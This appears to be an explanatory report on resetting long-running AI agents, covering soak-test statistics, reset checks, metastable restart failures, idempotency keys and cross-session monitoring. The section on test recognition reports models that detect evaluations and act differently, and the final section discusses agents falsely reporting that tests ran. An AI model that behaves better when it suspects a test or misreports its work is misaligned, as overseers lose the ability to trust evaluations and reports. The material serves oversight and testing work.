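Both experiments looked for trends with the Mann-Kendall test and measured them with Sen's slope. *On Software Ageing Indicators in OpenStack* (2024) describes this combination as common in aging research. The test counts the pairs of readings in which the later one is higher and the pairs in which it is lower. Without a trend, the two counts should be about equal. Sen's slope is the median of the slopes between all the pairs, so a few spikes hardly affect it. For the readings 10, 12, 11 and 14, five pairs rise and one falls, and the slope is about 1.2 per reading, although four readings are far too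 few to establish a trend.

A statistically significant trend can still be too small to matter. The fastest growth in the table, 8.2 megabytes an hour, would take about ten weeks to fill the rest of that machine's memory. The test can also find trends too easily, because it assumes that the readings are independent, but memory use usually changes little from one minute to the next. Santos and colleagues measured the memory of the whole machine, so some of the growth may come from the operating system. They present the growth as a symptom of aging, not as proof of a leak. Running the same machine for 48 hours without the program would show how much of the growth comes from the program.

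A soak test also finds only the aging that its workload causes. The researchers reviewed the code and found that two versions of the password manager kept a list of card numbers that grew with each new number and never shrank. But the test sent the same few numbers repeatedly, which may have kept the list short. The 2025 password manager grew about 16 times as fast as the 2026 JavaScript version, which received requests at longer intervals but was also a different program. An agent's soak test has the same weakness if it repeats ten tasks for 500 turns, because real work would fill the context with far more varied material.

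### How many clean runs are enough?

An agent may finish only a few tasks a day, so an operator can easily conclude too much from them. In a canary test on a web server, which may handle thousands of requests a minute, operators soon collect enough data to detect even small differences.

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate above p with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

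| Clean runs in a row | Failure rates they exclude |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 29 | Above 10% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

As a rule of thumb, n clean runs exclude failure rates above about 3/n, so excluding a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean runs. If one run fails, the operator needs 473 runs in total, with no second failure, to exclude the same rate. With a true failure rate of 1%, a sample of 100 requests, Amazon's minimum, would contain no failures 37% of the time.

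Comparing two instances takes even more runs, because chance affects both results. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. By that standard, distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 runs of each instance. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 runs of each, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

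Long tasks cost too much to run this many times. Anthropic's four-hour run that produced the music program cost $124. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $37,000, and two groups of 2,300 runs each would cost about $570,000.

Rare misconduct is the hardest kind to detect. An agent that does something seriously wrong in one session out of 1,000 would pass 300 tests without a fault 74% of the time, but if it handled 2,000 sessions a day, it would misbehave about twice a day. This calculation assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the real work. If the 300 tests consist of thirty runs on each of ten tasks, and only one task in a hundred leads the agent to misbehave, the tests will probably not include such a task.

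An operator can check for one known error much more effectively by returning the agent to the situation just before the error, instead of waiting for it to happen by chance. If the old instance repeats the error half the time and the new one 5% of the time, about 15 runs of each are enough to show the difference. This test doesn't check for other kinds of misconduct, for which the operator has to rely on monitoring and on tools that limit the damage.

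### A check for an agent reset

A harness can return an agent to an earlier situation only if that situation was saved. Before the reset, the harness should copy the full context, the notes, the sandbox files, the record of tool calls, and the version of every part of the agent, and store the copy where the agent can't change it. Unlike the copy Gray's operator took for later analysis, this one can also be run again. The session hasn't changed the model's weights, and everything else is text and files, so the harness can recreate the old instance almost exactly. The copy will be less exact if the provider hides the model's reasoning, and it will stop working when the provider withdraws the model.

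The check then has four steps:

1. The harness starts three instances, each in its own copy of the sandbox. One is the old instance, the second is the new one with its inherited notes, and the third is a control that has the instructions but no notes.
2. It gives all three the same tasks, several times each. The tools only imitate actions such as sending emails. Google gives the reason in its warning about artificial requests to a billing system, which might charge real customers.
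3. Some tasks depend on facts that the new instance should have inherited, and at least one recreates the situation in which the old instance went wrong.
4. The harness gives each new instance a long stretch of varied work and then repeats the tasks. The stretch should last at least as many turns as the old instance had run when it failed.

The pattern of results shows where the error came from.

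| Old instance | New, with notes | Control, without notes | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats it | Avoids it | Avoids it | The old context, which the reset cleared |
| Repeats it | Repeats it | Avoids it | The inherited notes |
| Repeats it | Repeats it | Repeats it | The instructions, tools, files or model |
| Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Unknown, because the test did not provoke the error |

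The last row is the easiest to misread. Without the old instance for comparison, an operator who saw the new one pass would conclude that the reset had worked. The control is a similar check on the inherited facts. If the control succeeds at a task without the notes, the new instance's success doesn't show that the notes survived.

Asking "Is the database read-only?" may put the idea into a context that didn't contain it, so it is better to ask the agent to save a record and see what it does. The operator should also test facts through tasks, because agents in AgingBench did worse on tasks that relied on facts than on direct questions. If the reset also brings in a different model, the operator should repeat the fact tasks some sessions later, because a new model can lose old facts as it rewrites the notes. Every test adds to the context, so the harness should run tests on copies of the context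 and discard the copies afterwards.

### Why a fresh instance says little about an old one

The long stretch of work in the fourth step is worth the resources it uses, because a test that gives a new instance one short task covers only the beginning of a session. In Serval's ledger experiment, a 200-step test would have missed nearly all the false reports of repeated codes.

An operator whose sessions run longer than its tests can either test longer sessions or run shorter ones. If the tests cover 200 steps and the harness resets the agent after 200, every session stays within the tested range. Frequent resets still have their usual drawbacks, but this is a reason to use them even if nobody knows whether the agent ages, because the operator has evidence only about the first 200 steps.

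Resets keep the context close to its tested condition, but the notes continue to grow. A test with empty notes is therefore weak evidence of how an instance will behave when it inherits the notes of 30 earlier sessions. The harness should test new instances with a recent copy of the real notes.

### When the model recognises the test

All these checks assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real work, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and in each of the three commercial families the newest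 model scored highest.

The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. It did not show whether they think about it unprompted or act on it, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, the models' visible reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 19% of single-prompt cases and in 6% of cases where the model controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but overall, suspicion did not seem to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

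*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger evidence from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research. When researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, its covert behaviour increased. Models probably also recognise tests more often than their visible reasoning shows. The paper cites Anthropic research that found signs of recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

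More runs do not solve this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tests and 25% of real sessions. Thousands of tests would measure the 5% more precisely but would not reveal the 25%. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove more generally that an average score can't reveal a difference between behaviour in tests and in use. The 299 clean runs therefore rule out a 1% failure rate only under test conditions.

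Comparing the old and new instances helps in part. If the old instance still makes its error in the test, any suspicion that it was being tested was not enough to suppress the error. But the new instance may be more likely to suspect a test, because an odd request in an empty context probably looks more like one than the same request at step 300 of a real job. The lower rate of suspicion in *SayDo*'s step-by-step episodes is consistent with this. The new instance might then behave well because it suspects a test, and the operator would wrongly credit the reset.

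Replaying recorded work with its original files and messages gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented task does, but some clues are hard to remove. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes situations where models are probably not yet used, so a model in such a situation has good reason to suspect a test.

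The surest way to keep the model from recognising a test is to measure its real work. The randomised comparison suggested earlier does this by letting some live sessions continue and handing others over to a fresh instance. Mistakes in live work have real consequences, so the comparison should start with a small share of low-risk tasks, and any action that can't be undone should still need approval. A few hundred sessions can be enough to compare rates of common errors, but for an error that occurs once in a thousand, the operator would again need tens of thousands.

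## When do restarts make things worse?

A restart discards useful state along with the bad and interrupts whatever the program was doing. It can therefore cause an overload, repeat the same failure indefinitely, or stop a payment halfway through. A successful restart can also hide a defect, because nobody has a reason to look for it while the service keeps recovering. All four problems have equivalents for AI agents. Concealment matters most for misconduct, because if a harness resets an agent after every lapse, no session contains more than one.

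### Cold starts

Many web services keep popular data in a cache, a fast store that answers most requests so that the database doesn't have to. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000. If the cache restarts empty at that load, all 3,000 requests go to the database, and most time out. The application stores an item in the cache only after the database returns it, so the cache stays nearly empty and the overload continues. Restarting the cache again would erase the few items it had stored.

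*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its trigger has ended. A system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload by itself. It is vulnerable if it works normally but a large enough disturbance could cause a lasting overload. Operators run vulnerable systems on purpose because they can handle more load. The service in the example would have to accept 300 requests a second instead of 3,000 to be sure of surviving an empty cache.

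Retries are the most common way for an overload to sustain itself. If clients retry a failed request at most twice, they can at most triple the load. A system that normally runs below a third of its capacity will therefore recover, provided the overload doesn't also reduce that capacity. If clients retry without limit, they can keep the system overloaded however low its normal load is.

Very small differences can determine whether a system recovers from a disruption. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues ran a database on three machines at about 6,200 requests a second, with clients that retried up to four times. When they cut the main machine's processor capacity by 78% for ten seconds, the database recovered. When they cut it by 80%, attempted requests rose to about 20,000 a second, successful ones fell to about 600, and the database didn't recover. Ending the cut one second earlier, or starting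 with 30% less load, prevented the failure.

The researchers also searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 metastable failures, and added one from inside Twitter. The public cases lasted from ten minutes to more than three days, most commonly 4 to 10 hours. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors and undetected bugs, such as a faulty configuration change. Around 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load, and 45% had more than one trigger. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable failures. The researchers often had to judge from a short report whether a feedback loop was present, so the counts are approximate.

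One of these failures began when operators of a Cassandra database restarted its servers for planned maintenance. Restarting them one at a time did not prevent an overload, because each restarted server had to catch up on the data it had missed, and the other servers had to supply that data while also carrying that server's share of the load. The overload lasted until the operators turned off a feature so that the servers could rejoin.

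At Twitter, a restart ended an overload instead of causing one. During a load test, requests queued up in a service's memory, and the program spent more time on garbage collection (clearing out memory it no longer needs). That slowed the work and lengthened the queue. The operators reduced the load to its pre-test level, but the service recovered only when they restarted it. A restart can end an overload if it clears the backlog that feeds it, but can start one if it clears a cache that was keeping the load down.

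Operators can protect a cold system by admitting only a little traffic until its cache fills, and by limiting retries. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using mathematical models and simulators to predict when a service is vulnerable. Operators can also keep the cache through the restart. Google's *In-place pod restarts* (2026) describes a Kubernetes feature that restarts a group of containers on the same machine, where their local caches are still warm. The feature also keeps their other files, so it won't clear a fault on the disk.

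An agent that starts cold has to relearn its job. Suppose the harness resets a coding agent whenever its context reaches 100,000 tokens, and a new instance needs to read 60,000 tokens to understand the project. That leaves 40,000 for new work. If each session also leaves half-finished changes that the next must sort out, the reading may grow to 80,000 tokens, which halves the work done per session and leaves even more unfinished. This loop is hypothetical, but an operator can look for it by measuring how much of each session is spent rereading. A good handoff reduces the rereading, much as a warm cache helps a restarted server recover faster, but both can carry a fault across the restart.

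### Restart loops

If the cause of a failure is still present after a restart, the program fails again, as Windows machines did in the CrowdStrike outage. Engineers respond by limiting the number of restarts or by waiting longer before each one.

Erlang, a programming language developed for telephone exchanges, limits how often it restarts crashed processes. An Erlang program consists of many small processes, and supervisors restart the ones that crash. According to Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour*, a supervisor by default allows one restart in five seconds. If a second is needed within that time, the supervisor stops all its processes and then itself. The supervisor above it then either restarts the whole group or stops as well. This repeats at each higher level until a wider restart clears the cause or the application shuts down.

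A restart limit has to account for both short bursts of crashes and slower, steady ones. Limits of five restarts in 30 seconds and one in six seconds permit the same long-run rate, but the second doesn't allow even two quick attempts. A process that crashes every six seconds never triggers the default limit, so it could restart 14,400 times a day. Limits at different levels also multiply, so if two levels each allow 10 restarts, a faulty process may restart 100 times before the application stops.

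Kubernetes relies on delays between restarts and by default keeps restarting a failing container indefinitely. Its *Pod Lifecycle* documentation gives the delays as 10, 20 and 40 seconds, doubling up to a maximum of five minutes. The delay resets to 10 seconds once a container has run for ten minutes without problems. A container that crashes as soon as it starts will therefore restart about 290 times a day.

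Kubernetes' *KEP-4603* (2024), a design proposal, explains why doubling the delay between restarts is a reasonable default. Kubernetes can't determine why a container failed, and the greatest danger is a failure that never clears. In a test with 110 pods (groups of containers) that crashed instantly and restarted without delay, the software that runs containers used ten times as much processor time. But with long delays, a container may sit idle for up to five minutes after the network has recovered, and in AI training one missing container can hold up the whole job. The proposal would start the delays at one second and cap them at one minute, as an optional feature for testing. It also reports that the original scheme was designed with little in mind beyond slowing down misbehaving containers, so an agent's operator has no reason to copy that scheme's delays.

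Waiting helps an agent if the cause of the failure is outside it and may pass, such as a website that is down, but not if the agent can't do the task. Suppose that a fresh attempt succeeds half the time on 60% of failed tasks, and the other 40% are impossible for that agent. Each further failure on a task makes it more likely that the task is impossible.

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
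|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 4% |

With these numbers, capping resets at three per task rescues 88% of the tasks that unlimited resets could rescue. The cap has to cover all levels together, because if each tool call, each subagent and the whole task gets three tries, one impossible request can run 27 times.

Unlimited resets also make it more likely that the harness accepts a wrong result. If an automatic test passes 5% of bad solutions, an agent that can't solve the problem has a 19% chance of getting a bad solution accepted within four independent attempts, and a 40% chance within ten. A result that passes on the tenth try should therefore be checked more carefully than one that passes on the first.

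The harness has to keep the reset count outside the agent and attach it to the task, because a new instance has no record of how many came before it. When the count reaches the cap, the harness can pass the problem up a level, as an Erlang supervisor does. The next level should change something the resets didn't, such as the inherited notes, the sandbox or the model, and after that a person should take over.

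### Interrupted work

A restart can interrupt a program after it has acted but before it has recorded the action. *VIGIL* (2025) describes an agent that scheduled reminders for its user. The reminder service took an average of 97 seconds to confirm each request, but the agent always announced success immediately. All the reminders went through, but if the harness had reset the agent during that delay, the new instance would have had no confirmation and might well have scheduled the reminder again.

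Engineers avoid such duplicates by making operations idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a spending limit to £500 is idempotent, but raising it by £100 is not. A payment isn't idempotent by default, but a unique key can make it so, as with the numbered refunds described earlier. If an agent has to pay £400 for invoice 1187, the key could be "payment for invoice 1187". The payment service has to record the key and make the payment in a single database transaction, so that neither can happen without the other. If the same key arrives again after a reset, the service returns the first result without paying again.

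This fails if the new instance makes up a new key, so ordinary code should derive the key from the task. It also fails if the service deletes old keys before the retry arrives.

Keys matter more for agents than for ordinary programs, because a language model rarely writes the same message twice. A filter that looks for identical emails would miss a second overdue notice with different wording. The key should describe the message's purpose, for example "overdue notice, customer 212, October".

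Many email systems don't accept idempotency keys, which would let them discard repeated messages. If the harness records a message as sent before sending it, a reset between the two steps can mean that the message never goes out. If it records the message afterwards, the same reset can lead to a second copy being sent. A second copy of a reminder does little harm, but for an order of 500 chairs it is safer to record first and have a person check whether the message went out.

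Users can cause duplicates as well. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the user's next message repeated the request 51.5% of the time after a failed turn and 12.6% of the time after a successful one. If the agent had sent an email but failed to tell the user, the repeated request would make it send the email again. But some users do want a second email, so the harness should ask the user when a new request matches a key it already has.

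### Defects that restarts hide

Engineers who build restart tools lend some support to Spinellis's objection that scheduled restarts hide bugs. Kubernetes' *KEP-5307*, a proposal for more flexible restart rules, warns that frequent restarts could "potentially mask the problem". For example, under the ten-minute rule, a container that fails after 11 minutes each time has its restart delay reset before every crash. It can restart about 130 times a day without building up the long delays that would draw attention to it.

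Operators may still choose to restart because users need the service now and a diagnosis may take days. Twitter's operators restored their service with a restart, and engineers later worked out the cause from the recorded measurements. A hasty diagnosis can also do more harm than a plain restart. After an outage of Amazon's SimpleDB in 2014, engineers decided that its servers should keep retrying a locking service instead of giving up, although retries had sustained the overload. About a year later, endless retries contributed to a similar failure in another Amazon database. At Spotify, engineers added logging after one outage to find its cause, and in the next outage the logging made every retry use more resources.

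The Twitter study also gives an example for the case against restarting. It reports that similar incidents recurred many times and that engineers responded to different symptoms by adding memory or servers or by making the code faster.

Incident studies only partly settle the dispute. In the 21 public cases that Huang, Magnusson and colleagues collected, engineers restarted something in 5 and rolled back a configuration in 3, with one case in both groups. A restart was the only listed remedy in one case, while more than half of the cases involved reducing the load. These counts show what engineers tried, but not which step ended the outage. The paper also cites two other studies. In a study of Azure incidents, Liu and colleagues found that restarting or moving processes was a common remedy. In a study of almost 600 public outages, Gunawi and colleagues found that the recovery process itself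 was often faulty or failed to run.

The survey gives no figure for how often engineers found the underlying cause, and published reports would be a poor basis for one because companies write them about outages they have investigated. A service that recovers at the first restart seldom gets a report, and these are the cases that worried Spinellis.

Restarting first seems right when users are waiting, as long as the operator saves the evidence and counts the restart. Counting exposes defects that restarts would otherwise hide. If a service normally needs two unplanned restarts a week, and they occur independently, chance alone will produce six or more in only about one week in 60. A week with six is a good reason to investigate, even if each restart worked.

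The same applies to agent resets. The harness should record the reason for each one, along with the task, the tools in use and the agent's release. If resets rise after a new release, the release is the likely cause. If they cluster around one tool, the tool's description may be at fault. The count should include users who abandon a conversation and start a new one with the same request. This is also a reset, but the harness may not detect it.

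### Misconduct spread over many sessions

Resets can hide a pattern of misconduct by dividing it into single incidents. Suppose a coding agent sometimes reports that it ran a test when it didn't. A reviewer who sees this once may reasonably call it a slip and reset the agent. The next instance has the same weights and does the same thing a week later, perhaps in front of a different reviewer. An alarm set for the second false report in a session will never trigger, because each session is reset after the first.

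Cruz's 2026 paper *VIGIL*, on a later version of the reminder study's system, argues that groups of agents fail in ways that monitors of single sessions can't detect. Its examples are gradual drift in behaviour, slowly increasing delays, and new kinds of failure that emerge only across sessions. VIGIL collects logs from all the agents, scores each event by fixed rules and keeps the scores after the sessions end. It also merges repeated signals and lets old ones fade.

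Cruz compared VIGIL with other monitors on 20 agents over seven episodes. VIGIL detected new kinds of failure by the fourth episode. Neither AgentSpec, which needs its rules in advance, nor ARM, which reacts only to large breaches of service targets, detected any. ARM also missed drift for five episodes. None of the systems raised a false alarm.

This is a small test by the system's own developer. The results were the same in all three repetitions, but VIGIL's detection is deterministic code, so the repetitions add little evidence. The test also covered only failures, not deliberate misconduct. An agent that misbehaves only rarely might escape detection, because each signal could fade before the next one arrives.

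Independent work supports the idea that different monitors find different problems. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) tested a document-processing system in 220 runs on data from 120 invented companies. A monitor of single runs found that one step treated every document as an invoice. Monitors that compared runs raised findings in 41% of them, such as records that were less complete than usual. All the monitors together produced 10,453 findings, and automatic sorting left about 2% for people to review, or roughly one per run. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, checking the record of each session's steps flagged only 6 of 55 problem sessions. Other evidence, such as how well the answers met the request, revealed the rest.

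Pooling the records from many sessions makes a pattern much easier to see. Suppose honest mistakes lead to a false test report in 1% of sessions, but one agent makes a false report in 4%. Over 500 sessions, that agent would make about 20 false reports instead of 5. Each looks like an honest mistake, but if sessions are independent, the chance of honest mistakes alone producing 20 or more is less than one in a million.

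Honest mistakes in an agent's progress reports should sometimes make its work look worse than it was. If errors were equally likely to go either way, 18 or more out of 20 would favour the agent in only about one in 5,000 sets of 20. That pattern doesn't prove intent, because a badly worded instruction or a faulty test tool could also produce it. But both explanations point to a cause that every new instance shares, so another reset won't remove it.

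These comparisons need records that the agent can't edit and that don't disappear with its sandbox. Someone also has to read those records across sessions, with incidents grouped by release. If the log identifies only the instance, the agent appears after every reset under a new name with no past incidents.
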